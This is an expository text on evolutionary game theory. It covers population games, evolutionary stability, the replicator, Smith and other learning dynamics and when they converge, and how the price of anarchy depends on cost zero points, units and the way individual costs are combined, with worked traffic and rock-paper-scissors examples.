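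A converse holds for matrix games. Suppose an evolutionarily stable x uses every strategy. All strategies earn the same against x, so (y − x)·Ax = 0. Subtracting this from (y − x)·Ay < 0 gives (y − x)·A(y − x) < 0 for nearby y ≠ x. Every feasible direction is a multiple of some such y − x, so Hofbauer and Sandholm conclude that the game is strictly contractive.

When payoffs are nonlinear, a condition that holds near one state may not hold at others. The earlier game for groups of four has two evolutionarily stable mixtures, at 1/4 and 3/4, so it cannot be contractive.

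Maynard Smith and Price's two-part definition still works for nonlinear payoffs if the tie-break applies only to nearby states. Without that limit, the mixture at 1/4 would fail the definition, because both strategies also earn the same at 3/4. Sandholm gives a third equivalent form, in which one threshold applies to all mutant groups, and any group whose share of the population is below it earns less than the incumbents.

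A weaker definition allows the threshold to depend on the mutant. *Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2020) shows that this matters when agents play in groups of three or more, because a strategy can then resist each mutant when that mutant is rare enough, even though no single threshold works for all mutants.

In a potential game expressed in payoffs, an evolutionarily stable state is a strict local maximum of the potential, because the potential falls along every short line leading away from it. The converse also holds when the payoff matrix is symmetric. Avramopoulos notes that recognising an evolutionarily stable strategy is coNP-complete even for symmetric matrices, so no known method is efficient in every case. By contrast, checking whether a matrix game is contractive needs only a routine eigenvalue calculation.

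### Which games belong to which class

| Game | Has a potential? | Contractive? | Evolutionarily stable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, link costs never fall with load | Yes | Yes | The equilibrium, if there is only one |
| Hawk-Dove, one population | Yes | Strictly | Half Hawk, half Dove |
| Hawk-Dove, two populations | Yes | No | The two pure equilibria |
| Coordination, payoff rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) | Yes | No | Both pure states |
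| Rock-paper-scissors, w > l | No | Strictly | One third each |
| Rock-paper-scissors, w = l | No | Yes, always with equality | None |
| Rock-paper-scissors, w < l | No | No | None |

In the coordination game, a switch to strategy 1 raises its payoff and lowers the payoff of strategy 2, so switching reinforces itself. The game has the same potential as the earlier coordination game with rows (4, 0) and (3, 2). This potential is convex, so agents whose switches raise it may all end up using strategy 1 or all end up using strategy 2, although the payoff is twice as high when everyone uses strategy 2. Adding a third strategy with payoff 3 against itself gives the game seven equilibria, but only the three pure states are local maxima of the potential.

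Some games with many strategies are contractive but have no potential. In the war of attrition, for example, two contestants choose how long to wait for a prize, and both bear the cost of waiting until the first one leaves. The quantity (y − x)·A(y − x) equals minus a sum of squares, each multiplied by the extra cost of waiting one step longer, so it is never positive. But with three or more waiting times, the two sides of the matrix test differ by the value of the prize, so the game has no potential.

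Hawk-Dove is no longer contractive when two populations play it. If their shares of Hawks change by δ_1 and δ_2, the contractive expression equals −4δ_1δ_2, which is positive when the shares move in opposite directions. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove more generally that if payoffs never depend on an agent's own population, the game can be contractive only if the contractive expression is always zero, as in zero-sum games between two populations.

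## How behaviour changes over time

A population game gives the cost of every strategy at every state, but it does not determine how a population moves from one state to the next. That also depends on how agents switch strategies. Sandholm assumes that agents reconsider only occasionally, because the game is one of many things in their lives, and that when they do, they respond to current costs without trying to forecast future ones. Each assumption makes the other more reasonable. For example, if few drivers switch routes in a given week, a road that is quick now will probably still be quick next week.

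### From individual switches to the mean dynamic

A revision protocol gives, for each pair of strategies i and j, the rate ρ_ij(x) at which a user of i switches to j when the state is x. Suppose each of N agents has an alarm clock that rings at random times, on average R times per unit of time, where R is at least any agent's total switching rate. When the clock of a user of i rings, she switches to j with probability ρ_ij(x)/R and otherwise stays with i.

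In a short time dt, the Nx_i users of i hear about Nx_i R dt rings, so about Nx_i ρ_ij(x) dt of them switch to j. The clock rate R cancels. Adding up arrivals and departures and dividing by N gives the mean dynamic,

x_i′ = Σ_j x_j ρ_ji(x) − x_i Σ_j ρ_ij(x),

where x_i′ is the rate of change of x_i. The first sum is the inflow from other strategies and the second is the outflow to them.

The path of a finite population is random, because it depends on whose clock rings and what she then does. Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that this randomness fades as the population grows, provided the mean dynamic is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its rates of change at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Then, for any finite time T and any ε > 0, the probability that the random path stays within ε of the solution of the mean dynamic from time 0 to time T approaches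 1 as N goes to infinity. When N is large, even a short interval contains many switches, and each moves the state by only 1/N, so the switching probabilities stay nearly the same and the law of large numbers applies.

The theorem holds only over finite periods of time. Suppose the agents in a Hawk-Dove game abandon their strategies at a rate that falls as their payoff rises, and then copy a random member of the population. The mean dynamic takes any mixed population to half Hawks and keeps it there. But in a finite population, chance copying eventually leaves only Hawks or only Doves, and after that no agent has a different strategy to copy. A larger population makes this take longer but does not prevent it.

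If agents sometimes choose every strategy, no strategy disappears for good, and the random process has a long-run distribution over states. Park and colleagues cite results showing that, as N grows, this distribution concentrates around the smallest set of states that attracts every path of the mean dynamic. In a coordination game that set contains several equilibria, and other methods are needed to find which of them a finite population mostly occupies.

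### Replicator and Smith dynamics on two roads

The replicator dynamic can come from a simple kind of imitation. A driver who reconsiders picks another driver at random and compares their costs. If the other driver's cost is lower, she copies him with a probability proportional to the difference. Write [a]₊ for a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. She meets a user of j with probability x_j, so ρ_ij = x_j[c_i − c_j]₊. Substituting this into the mean dynamic gives

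x_i′ = x_i Σ_j x_j(c_j − c_i) = x_i(x·c(x) − c_i(x)),

because [a]₊ − [−a]₊ = a.

Smith proposed a different dynamic in 1984, for drivers adjusting their routes. It changes one step of the imitation rule. The driver picks a route from a list of all routes, instead of picking another driver, so ρ_ij = [c_i − c_j]₊ and

x_i′ = Σ_j x_j[c_j − c_i]₊ − x_i Σ_j [c_i − c_j]₊.

On Pigou's two roads, road 2 costs x, the share of drivers who use it, and is cheaper than road 1 by 1 − x. Under Smith's rule, the share 1 − x still on road 1 switches at the rate 1 − x, so

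x′ = (1 − x)².

Under the replicator dynamic the average cost is 1 − x + x², which exceeds the cost of road 2 by (1 − x)², so

x′ = x(1 − x)².

If everyone starts on road 1, x stays at 0 under the replicator dynamic because there is nobody on road 2 to copy, just as there are no Hawks to copy in a population of all Doves. This state is not an equilibrium, since road 2 is empty and has zero cost. Under the Smith dynamic, the solution from the same start is x = t/(1 + t), so half the drivers have moved to road 2 by time 1 and 90% by time 9.

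| Share on road 2 at the start | Smith: time to reach 50% | Smith: time to reach 90% | Replicator: time to reach 50% | Replicator: time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | never | never |
| 1% | 1.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 15.8 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 8.9 | 3.1 | 13.3 |

Both dynamics slow down near the equilibrium, because the advantage of road 2 disappears as it fills up. The replicator dynamic, unlike the other, is also slow at the start, when few drivers use road 2.

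Sandholm shows that a state like x = 0 is never stable under imitation, and that no path that starts with every strategy in use can approach it. He also points out that the problem comes from relying on imitation alone. If drivers use Smith's rule for a fraction δ of their decisions and imitation for the rest, x′ = (δ + (1 − δ)x)(1 − x)², which is positive at x = 0 for any positive δ.

Protocols also differ in how much an agent has to know. In terms of costs, the five dynamics that Sandholm treats as basic compare as follows.

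| Dynamic | What an agent does when she reconsiders | What she has to know | Does it rest only at equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Picks a random agent and may copy her if her cost is lower | Her own cost and that agent's | No |
| Smith | Picks a strategy from the full list and may switch if it costs less | Her own cost and that strategy's, even if nobody uses it | Yes |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | Picks a strategy from the full list and may switch if it costs less than the population's average | That strategy's cost and the average cost | Yes |
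| Best response | Switches to the strategy with the lowest cost | Which strategy costs least | Yes |
| Logit | Chooses at random, favouring strategies with low costs | The costs of all strategies | No, but its rest points are near equilibria if choices are not too noisy |

The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic is a continuous version of the adjustment rule in Nash's 1951 existence proof. Sandholm doubts that it describes real agents well, because few people know the average cost in a population unless a planner publishes it. Smith's rule requires less information, but a driver still needs a source such as a map or navigation app to learn the travel time on a road that nobody uses.

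### Convergence in potential games

When agents move from i to j, they change the total x·c, with costs held fixed, by c_j − c_i per unit of mass. The Smith dynamic therefore changes this total at the rate

x′·c(x) = −Σ_i Σ_j x_i [c_i − c_j]₊².

This sum is negative except at equilibrium, where every strategy in use has the lowest cost. For the replicator dynamic, each term has an extra factor x_j, and the sum equals minus the variance of costs across the population. That variance is also zero when all the strategies in use have the same cost but an unused one has a lower cost.

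In a potential game the slopes of the potential f match the cost differences, so f changes at the rate x′·c(x), which is negative whenever the population moves. A function that always falls along the paths of a dynamic is called a Lyapunov function. It rules out cycles, because the population cannot return to an earlier state, where f was higher. On Pigou's roads, f falls at the rate (1 − x)³ under the Smith dynamic.

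All the dynamics in the table except logit lower f in this way, so their paths approach rest states in every potential game. Under the Smith, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and best response dynamics, these rest states are equilibria. The logit dynamic lowers a modified potential and approaches a nearby state instead. An isolated equilibrium is stable under the Smith dynamic exactly when it is a local minimum of f.

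A population can violate a constraint on its way to an equilibrium that satisfies it. *Hierarchical Decision-Making in Population Games* simulates the simple version of Braess's network, in which everyone ends up on the new link, with a cap of 15% of drivers on one of the old routes. The equilibrium satisfies the cap, but drivers who choose their own routes exceed it on the way. The paper proposes a navigation app with three channels. Drivers choose a channel knowing only each channel's average travel time, and each channel divides its users among the routes within limits that keep total traffic within the cap at all times. If the cap is instead 90% on the route over the new link, the system settles with 90% of drivers on that route. When the rest split evenly between the old routes, the average cost is 1.905, compared with 2 without the cap.

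### Convergence in contractive games

A contractive game need not have a potential, so the Lyapunov function has to come from the dynamic. For the replicator dynamic and an equilibrium x*, it is

H(x) = Σ x*_i ln(x*_i/x_i),

summed over the strategies that x* uses. H is the relative entropy of x* with respect to x, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. It is zero at x* and positive elsewhere. Its rate of change is

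−Σ x*_i x_i′/x_i = −Σ x*_i (x·c(x) − c_i(x)) = −(x − x*)·c(x).

In a strictly contractive game, Minty's inequality holds strictly at x*, so (x − x*)·c(x) is positive at every other state and H falls until the population reaches x*. This requires only that the population starts with some users of every strategy that x* uses. The same calculation shows that an evolutionarily stable state attracts every path that meets this condition and starts close enough to it.

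The Smith, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and best response dynamics each have their own Lyapunov function, and they converge to the set of equilibria from every starting state, even if the game is only weakly contractive. The function for the Smith dynamic is ½ Σ_i Σ_j x_i[c_i − c_j]₊², which measures how much agents could still gain by switching. Sandholm wrote in 2015 that it was an open question whether imitative dynamics other than the replicator converge from every starting state in contractive games.

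### Rock-paper-scissors and other failures

Standard rock-paper-scissors, where wins and losses are equal in size, satisfies the contractive condition, always with equality. The quantity (x − x*)·c(x) is zero at every state, so H never changes under the replicator dynamic and the population circles the equilibrium forever. Because x* has equal shares, keeping H constant means keeping the product of the three shares constant. If a population starts at 50% Rock, 25% Paper and 25% Scissors, this product stays at 1/32 and the share of each move swings between about 19% and 50%.

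The other four basic dynamics converge to the equilibrium in this game. Imitation behaves differently because both the inflow to a strategy and the outflow from it are proportional to its current share. In the other four, agents can also adopt a strategy that few agents use, which moves the population inward.

If a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, none of the five dynamics converges to the equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamic, H rises and the population spirals outward until it is almost all Rock, then almost all Paper, then almost all Scissors, and so on. In Sandholm's example, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −2, the population settles into cycles that keep all three moves in use under the other four dynamics.

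Cycling can also keep a strategy in use when another always earns more. To this version of the game, Hofbauer and Sandholm added a fourth move, Twin, which works exactly like Scissors but always earns 0.1 less. Twin survives under the Smith dynamic because agents compare it with their present strategy, and it looks like an improvement whenever Rock or Paper is doing badly. Its share keeps returning to at least 10% of the population even if it earns 0.31 less than Scissors. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of Twin to Scissors shrinks steadily, and Twin dies out.

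Sandholm describes the hypnodisk, a three-strategy game in which a very wide class of dynamics fails to converge to equilibrium. Its only equilibrium is at equal shares. Near that equilibrium the payoffs are those of a coordination game and push the population outward. Far from it they push the population inward, and in between the direction of the push rotates continuously from outward to inward. Any dynamic that is Lipschitz continuous, moves in a direction that would raise the average payoff if payoffs stayed fixed, and rests only at equilibria must end up cycling in the ring between the two regions, unless it starts exactly at the equilibrium. With four strategies the replicator dynamic can be chaotic, so that paths from nearly identical states separate at an exponential rate.

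### Updating in rounds

Many real systems adjust in rounds, as when an internet router changes its traffic split at intervals. The natural rule for rounds is Hedge, which multiplies each share x_i by exp(−αc_i(x)), where α is the step size, and then rescales. For small α, the new share is close to x_i(1 − αc_i(x))/(1 − α x·c(x)), which is the discrete-time replicator dynamic. Adding the same constant to every cost changes this dynamic but not Hedge. As α shrinks, the path approaches that of the continuous replicator dynamic.

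With larger steps, the population can overshoot. Suppose two identical roads each cost as much as the share of drivers on them. The even split is globally evolutionarily stable, and the continuous replicator dynamic reaches it from any start with both roads in use. Under Hedge with step size α, a small deviation from the even split is multiplied by 1 − α/2 each round, so the population converges if α is less than 4. With α = 6, the share of drivers on the first road ends up alternating between 93% and 7%, as most drivers move each round to the road that was nearly empty the round before. On Pigou's two roads, no step size causes this, because road 2 never costs more than road 1 and so its share of drivers never falls.

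Avramopoulos proved that, with a suitable rule for choosing the step size α, every evolutionarily stable state attracts the discrete-time replicator dynamic from nearby states that use all of its strategies, even with nonlinear costs and several populations. His proof uses the same relative entropy H. In one round, H changes by at most the product of two factors, minus 1. The first factor is below 1 by roughly α(x − x*)·c(x), the decrease in H that the continuous dynamic would produce. The second is above 1 because of overshooting, but only by an amount proportional to α², so H decreases when α is small enough.

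His rule starts each round with a trial step size and halves it until a test guarantees that H will fall. This is more demanding than using a fixed α, but Avramopoulos could not prove that a small fixed α is always enough. He argues that a small enough fixed α brings the population arbitrarily close to the equilibrium and keeps it there. He also gives a simple traffic-routing game in which Hedge is chaotic for some step size. Traffic-routing games with increasing link costs have a convex potential and converge under every continuous dynamic discussed above, so the chaos comes entirely from the step size.

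### Rules that give recent payoffs more weight

Under the replicator dynamic, a strategy's share is proportional to its starting share times the exponential of its total payoff so far. Every past payoff counts equally, however old it is. Higher-order replicator dynamics add a second term to this total by passing the payoffs through a filter with its own memory.

*Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) shows that a suitable filter can produce convergence in rock-paper-scissors where it otherwise fails. In the paper's example, a payoff received τ units of time ago gets weight 1 + e^(−τ) + e^(−2τ), so the newest payoffs count three times as much as very old ones. The population then spirals in to equal shares in the standard game. The paper's theorem covers any contractive game with an isolated equilibrium at which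 every strategy is in use, provided that the filter is strictly passive. For a filter of this kind, passivity means that when payoffs oscillate at any frequency, the filter's output leads or lags them by at most a quarter of a cycle.

The theorem applies only when the population starts near the equilibrium. Abdelraouf and colleagues also prove convergence from every start, but only for strictly contractive games with a symmetric payoff matrix, such as a three-route network with equilibrium shares 4/11, 6/11 and 1/11. Games with a symmetric matrix have a potential, so the ordinary replicator dynamic already converges in them if every strategy is in use at the start. The new rules therefore make the most difference in games like rock-paper-scissors, where it is still an open question whether they converge from every start.

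In a later paper, *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) construct, for any filter that is not passive and any number of strategies from three up, a strictly contractive game whose equilibrium is unstable. One of their filters gives a payoff from τ time units ago the extra weight e^(−τ) − e^(−2τ), which is zero for the newest payoffs and greatest for those about 0.7 units old. With this filter, the equilibrium is unstable in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth about 2.9 and a loss about −2.4. The ordinary replicator dynamic converges in that game, so the instability comes from the added memory.

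They also prove that no filter whose own memory fades can reach certain equilibria, such as the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game. A rule that gradually forgets all past payoffs can always be tuned to have a stable state, but that state is generally not an equilibrium. Agents who follow such a rule choose as in the logit rule, favouring strategies with high payoffs without choosing only the best. On Pigou's roads, a rule that forgets at rate 1 and adds new payoffs with weight 1 rests with 60% of drivers on road 2, compared with 100% at equilibrium. With ten times the weight on new payoffs, it rests at 84%. Greater weight brings the resting state closer to equilibrium, but in other games it can make that state unstable.

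### Payoffs that respond with a lag

Payoffs can also be delayed. An app may update travel times slowly, or a price may take weeks to react to demand. On the two identical roads, suppose that the reported cost of each road moves toward the true cost at a rate of one tenth of the gap per unit of time, and that drivers follow the replicator dynamic using the reported costs. Without the lag, a small deviation from the even split halves about every 1.4 units. With the lag, traffic swings from one road to the other and back about every 29 units, and each full swing is about a quarter the size of the one before. In standard rock-paper-scissors, the same lag turns the closed loops near the equilibrium into outward spirals.

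Park and colleagues give a general framework for such cases, in which payoffs follow their own differential equation but settle at the values of an ordinary population game whenever the population settles. It covers payoffs that lag behind and payoffs that anticipate a trend. They check a form of passivity separately for the payoff process and for the agents' protocol, then combine the two results, instead of looking for a single Lyapunov function. For protocols such as Smith's, they find how much smoothing and anticipation is compatible with convergence when the underlying payoffs are linear in the state and contractive, or have a strictly concave potential.

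*Hierarchical Decision-Making in Population Games* (2025) proves a weaker result for payoff processes that generalise potential games by adding memory. Under dynamics such as Smith's, the population approaches a best response to the payoffs that agents currently see. Those payoffs may still be changing, and the population may keep adjusting to them. The population is guaranteed to approach the equilibria of the underlying game only if its rate of change tends to zero.

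## Where costs and payoffs are not interchangeable

Agents in a population game choose by comparing the costs of their strategies, so their behaviour depends on cost differences. A planner assessing the whole population adds up the costs themselves. Reversing every sign and having agents maximise instead of minimise affects neither calculation. But analysts who switch between costs and payoffs usually move the zero point too. This changes the planner's total, though not the differences, and can matter a great deal.

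| | Reverse the sign and the aim | Add a constant to every cost | Add the same function of the state to every cost | Multiply every cost by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria and evolutionarily stable states | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Continuous replicator dynamic | Same | Same | Same | Same paths, new speed |
| Discrete rule with factors 1 − εc_i | Same | New step size | Step size that varies with the state | New step size |
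| Total cost at equilibrium minus least total cost | Same | Same | Can change | Changes in proportion |
| Ratio of these two totals | Same | Changes | Can change | Same |

### Ratios of cost and ratios of welfare

In Pigou's example, total cost is 1 at equilibrium and 3/4 at the optimum. As payoffs, these totals are −1 and −3/4, and their ratio is still 4/3. Milchtaich defines the price of anarchy for payoffs as this ratio, assuming that the total payoff is never positive.

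Now suppose each trip is worth v to the driver and everyone still has to travel. Welfare, the value of the trips minus their cost, is v − 1 at equilibrium and v − 3/4 at the optimum.

| Value of a trip, v | Welfare at equilibrium | Greatest possible welfare | Welfare ratio | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 4/3 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.25 | 0.97 | 4/3 |

The drivers do the same thing in every row and waste the same amount, 1/4, but the welfare ratio ranges from 0 to nearly 1. If v is 0.9, the ratio is negative.

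The 4/3 bound still limits the loss of welfare. Its proof shows that on any network with affine link costs, the equilibrium cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most a quarter of the equilibrium cost. The total value of the trips is the same in both cases, so the welfare loss equals this difference in cost. If the trips are together worth at least twice their equilibrium cost, welfare at equilibrium is therefore at least 80% of its maximum.

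Researchers usually prove separate bounds for games with costs and games with payoffs. Roughgarden calls a game with costs (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*, the costs that players would have if each switched alone from s to her strategy in s* add up to at most λC(s*) + μC(s), where C is total cost. At an equilibrium s no such switch lowers a player's cost, so C(s) is at most λC(s*) + μC(s), and hence at most λ/(1 − μ) times C(s*). For payoffs, the corresponding sum must be at least λW(s*) − μW(s), where W is total payoff, and an equilibrium then achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the maximum total payoff.

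Substituting W = −C turns the first definition into the second with the sign of μ reversed, so the algebra is the same. But the bounds need nonnegative totals, and positive costs become positive payoffs only after adding a value for taking part, which can break the inequality. For affine congestion games with finitely many players, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. Adding a total value V raises the left side by V and the right side by 2V, so an analyst has to look for new constants. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) is an example of this separate work, deriving for costs a counterpart to an existing linear program for the best bound in games that maximise welfare.

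Kesselheim (2020), in *Inefficiencies in Cost and Market Sharing Games*, gives two similar games with very different ratios between the equilibrium and the optimum. In the first, n players each choose one of two facilities and split its cost with its other users. One facility costs n and the other slightly more than 1. If everyone uses the expensive one, each pays 1, and a player who switched alone would pay slightly more. This is therefore an equilibrium, and it costs almost n times the optimum. In the second game, n firms each choose a market and split its demand with the other firms in it. One market is worth slightly more than n and the rest are worth 1 each. All the firms choose the large market and earn about n in total, although they could earn about 2n − 1 by spreading out. In market-sharing games, the optimum is never more than twice the equilibrium. With ten players, the ratios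 in the two games are about 10 and 1.9.

The market game is a congestion game in which each market has a negative cost, so its formulas differ from those of a cost-sharing game only in sign. But comparing the two games mixes the change of sign with a change in incentives, because players gain when others share their cost and lose when others share their market. Rewriting each firm's payoff in the market game as a cost of 11 minus that payoff isolates the effect of switching from payoffs to costs. With ten firms, total cost is then about 100 at equilibrium and 91 at the optimum, and the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.10 although incentives are unchanged.

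### The zero point

The same thing happens when an analyst lengthens a trip. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, consider drivers who must all cross an access road before choosing a route. If the access road takes one unit of time in Pigou's example, the cost ratio falls from 4/3 to 2/1.75, or 1.14, although no driver does anything differently. Shilov, He and colleagues regard this as a distortion, since no policy can affect the access road. Correa and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why real road networks come out as fairly efficient. Both positions are reasonable, because Correa and colleagues measure waste as a share of the whole trip, while *Invariant Price of Anarchy* measures it as a share of what a planner could change.

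As a remedy, Shilov, He and colleagues measure each traveller's saving relative to a reservation cost, the cost at which she would give up the trip. The access road adds the same amount to the travel cost and the reservation cost, so it cancels out. But in Pigou's example the reservation cost is the trip value v, so the ratio of total savings now depends on a number that is hard to observe. In their application they assume the reservation cost is large, because the travellers have no convenient alternative. A large value pushes the ratio towards 1, whatever the roads are like.

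Adding a function of the state to every cost can change more than the ratio. Suppose that fumes from one of Pigou's roads reach all drivers equally, whichever road they take. Like the noise from the town's pool, the fumes do not change the equilibrium, so everyone still takes road 2.

| Added to every driver's cost | Total cost with a share x on road 2 | Optimal x | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
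| Nothing | 1 − x + x² | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| x (fumes from road 2) | 1 + x² | 0 | 2 |
| 1 − x (fumes from road 1) | 2 − 2x + x² | 1 | 1 |

Traffic counts would be identical in the three cases, so an analyst who infers costs from drivers' choices can't tell which row describes the town. The analyst can infer only the differences in cost between strategies. Equilibrium depends only on those differences, but any claim about efficiency needs other evidence, such as measurements of the fumes.

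Such additions don't affect the continuous replicator dynamic either. *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) notes that its paths stay the same if one adds a constant to any single column of the payoff matrix. For example, adding 1 to the Hawk column in Hawk-Dove raises the payoff of everyone who meets a Hawk by 1. Hawk's advantage is still 1 − 2h when a share h plays Hawk, so the population still moves toward half Hawks. But the share of Hawks that gives the highest average payoff moves from zero to a quarter.

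### Updating in rounds needs a zero

The discrete-time replicator dynamic, a linear rule that multiplies each share by 1 − εc_i before rescaling, depends on where the zero point of cost is set. Suppose two roads cost 0.5 and 1, and ε = 0.5. The factors are 0.75 and 0.5, so the ratio of the first road's share to the second's is multiplied by 1.5 in one round. Adding 0.5 to both costs changes the factors to 0.5 and 0.25, so the ratio doubles instead. Adding 1 makes the second factor zero, so everyone leaves the second road after one round. Adding more than 1 makes that factor negative, and the rule no longer makes sense.

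Adding K to every cost has the same effect as changing the step size from ε to ε/(1 − εK). The factor 1 − εc_i also equals ε(1/ε − c_i), so the rule, though written only in costs, works as if each trip were worth 1/ε and agents moved in proportion to its net value.

Avramopoulos uses payoffs between 0 and 1 for matrix games, which keeps the factors 1 + αF_i positive for every positive step α. If the same game is written with costs 1 − F_i, the step can be at most 1. A step of 5 with payoffs gives the same rule as a step of 5/6 with costs. His normalisation loses no generality because he chooses the step size afterwards in his theorem, but it would matter to someone who fixed the step first.

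Whether the constant affects stability depends on the game. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) prove that when finitely many players adjust their mixed strategies by the linear rule, play converges to a Nash equilibrium in every congestion game. The result holds from any start that uses all strategies, as long as all the factors are positive. The expected value of Rosenthal's potential falls in every round. A constant that keeps the factors positive can therefore change how fast play converges in these games, but not whether it converges.

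In rock-paper-scissors, background fitness can determine whether equal shares are stable in discrete time. Suppose a win is worth 2, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and each strategy grows in proportion to a background fitness b plus its payoff. The continuous replicator dynamic converges to equal shares for every b. In the discrete version, a linear approximation near equal shares gives stability only if b is greater than 2. With b = 1.5, small deviations grow by about 2.4% a round, even though every growth factor is positive. With b = 3, they shrink by about 1.5% a round. Gomes (2012) also includes initial fitness among the things that determine the outcome of a discrete-time game.

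An added constant does not affect Hedge, but Hedge can still be less stable than the linear rule. Palaiopanos and colleagues show that when two players choose between two identical resources, Hedge with a very large step can fall into a two-round cycle like the one on the two identical roads, while the linear rule converges with the same ε. In biology, the zero point is often not arbitrary. If a generation reproduces all at once, background fitness is the number of offspring an animal would have without the contest, which a biologist can count.

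### Staying at home

Drivers who minimise cost would never travel if they could stay at home at zero cost. The standard model avoids this by fixing the number of trips. To let the number vary, an analyst has to give staying at home a cost equal to the benefit the person loses by not travelling.

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2011), in *Bottleneck Links, Variable Demand, and the Tragedy of the Commons*, consider a single road. A trip is worth 1 to everyone and costs x^d when a share x of the population travels. The cost never exceeds 1, so at equilibrium everyone travels, each trip costs 1, and nobody gains anything. With d = 10, welfare is highest when 79% travel, because each trip then costs about 0.09 and the total net benefit is 0.72. The ratio of equilibrium to optimal welfare is therefore zero, as it is for d = 1, so no useful general bound on it exists without strong assumptions.

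Cole and colleagues instead minimise the "combined cost", which is the travel cost of those who go plus the lost benefit of those who stay. It equals a constant minus the net benefit, so both measures have the same optimum. In the example, the combined cost is 1 at equilibrium and 0.28 at the optimum, a ratio of 3.51. This is the same ratio as for Pigou's roads with degree 10, because staying at home now counts as a cost of 1, like taking the road that always costs 1. They prove that, in general, the worst-case ratio is no larger when people can stay at home than when demand is fixed, so the 4/3 bound for affine costs still holds.

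People usually value a trip differently, and in equilibrium those who value it most travel, with the last traveller indifferent between going and staying home. Suppose benefits fall evenly from 2 to 0 across the population, and the road costs each traveller x when a share x of the population travels. At equilibrium two thirds travel, and both the cost and the last traveller's benefit are 2/3. The share that maximizes net benefit is one half. Net benefit is 4/9 at equilibrium and 1/2 at the optimum, a ratio of 0.89. Combined cost, which adds the benefits forgone by those who stay home to the cost of travel, is 5/9 at equilibrium and 1/2 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.11.

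Costs can therefore handle variable demand, provided that the model includes the information about benefits that a payoff model would need. Demand can also vary for reasons unrelated to the roads. Wang, Doan and Chen (2013), in *Price of Anarchy for Non-atomic Congestion Games with Stochastic Demands*, treat the number of travellers as random and derive bounds on the price of anarchy for polynomial costs.

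### Adding up different people's minutes

Each driver compares routes only for herself, so defining an equilibrium requires no common unit across people, but defining total cost does. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2002), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, measure the quality of traffic by the sum of travel times. This sum weights everyone's minutes equally, so it is equivalent to a sum in money only if everyone values time equally.

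Suppose that half of Pigou's drivers value a unit of time at 4 euros and the other half at 1 euro. With no toll, everyone still takes road 2, and the total cost is 2.50 euros. The cheapest arrangement puts the first group on road 2, which then takes half a unit of time, and the second group on road 1, for a total of 1.50 euros. The ratio of the two costs is 5/3, which exceeds the 4/3 bound even though both roads have affine delays. The proof of the bound fails because the number of drivers who cause a delay no longer determines how much the delay costs. If the two groups swapped roads, total time would be the same, but the cost would rise to 2.25 euros.

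Any toll between 0.50 and 2 euros on road 2 separates the groups correctly. But people may value their time highly because they are rich, so adding up euros gives more weight to rich people's minutes. A planner can reasonably choose to count everyone's minutes equally for fairness, even if this does not measure how much people care.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, point out that the usual price of anarchy also depends on the arbitrary unit of each player's utility. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that reproduces the figures in their example, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. The best total is 6 and the equilibrium total is 4, a ratio of 3/2. Tripling the first player's payoffs does not change her preferences, but it raises the equilibrium total to 8 and the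 best total to 13, reached when she alone defects, so the ratio rises to 13/8.

They propose multiplying the players' gains instead of adding them. The highest possible product is 9, and the product at equilibrium is 4. Tripling one player's gains triples both products, so the ratio stays at 9/4. For the same reason, the ratio between two products of savings does not depend on whether each group counts in minutes or euros. The method still needs a zero point for each player, which they take from an outcome where nobody obtains any resource.

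The choice of method can reverse a policy recommendation. Shilov, He and colleagues compare no toll with a toll of 4 on the congested link of a small network with two travellers. They divide the optimum by the equilibrium, so a lower ratio is better.

| How the planner combines savings | No toll | Toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Product | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Smallest saving only | 1.143 | 1.143 |

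They also simulate 14,178 trips in Zurich by business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre makes traffic much more efficient when measured by the sum, but not by the other two measures. Measured by the smallest saving, none of the tolls in the range does better than charging nothing. These tolls are below a tenth of a centime per kilometre, so the simulation is more useful as evidence that rankings can change than as guidance on what to charge.

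### Uncertain delays

Expected delay measures disutility only for people who are indifferent to risk, such as a commuter who does not mind whether a trip takes 30 minutes for certain or has an even chance of taking 20 or 40. Suppose Pigou's road 2 is clear on half of all days and takes 2x on the others, and drivers cannot tell in advance which days are which. The expected delay is x, as before, and drivers who minimise expected delay all take road 2. If drivers instead minimise the expected square of the delay, road 2 costs them ½(2x)² = 2x² and road 1 costs them 1. The two are equal at x = 0.71, so 29% of the drivers take road 1, which is slower on average but reliable. Expected delay per driver falls from 1 to 0.79.

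When delays are certain, squaring them does not change the equilibrium, but it does change the efficiency ratio. In Pigou's example, the cost of road 2 becomes x², and the ratio rises from 4/3 to 1.626.

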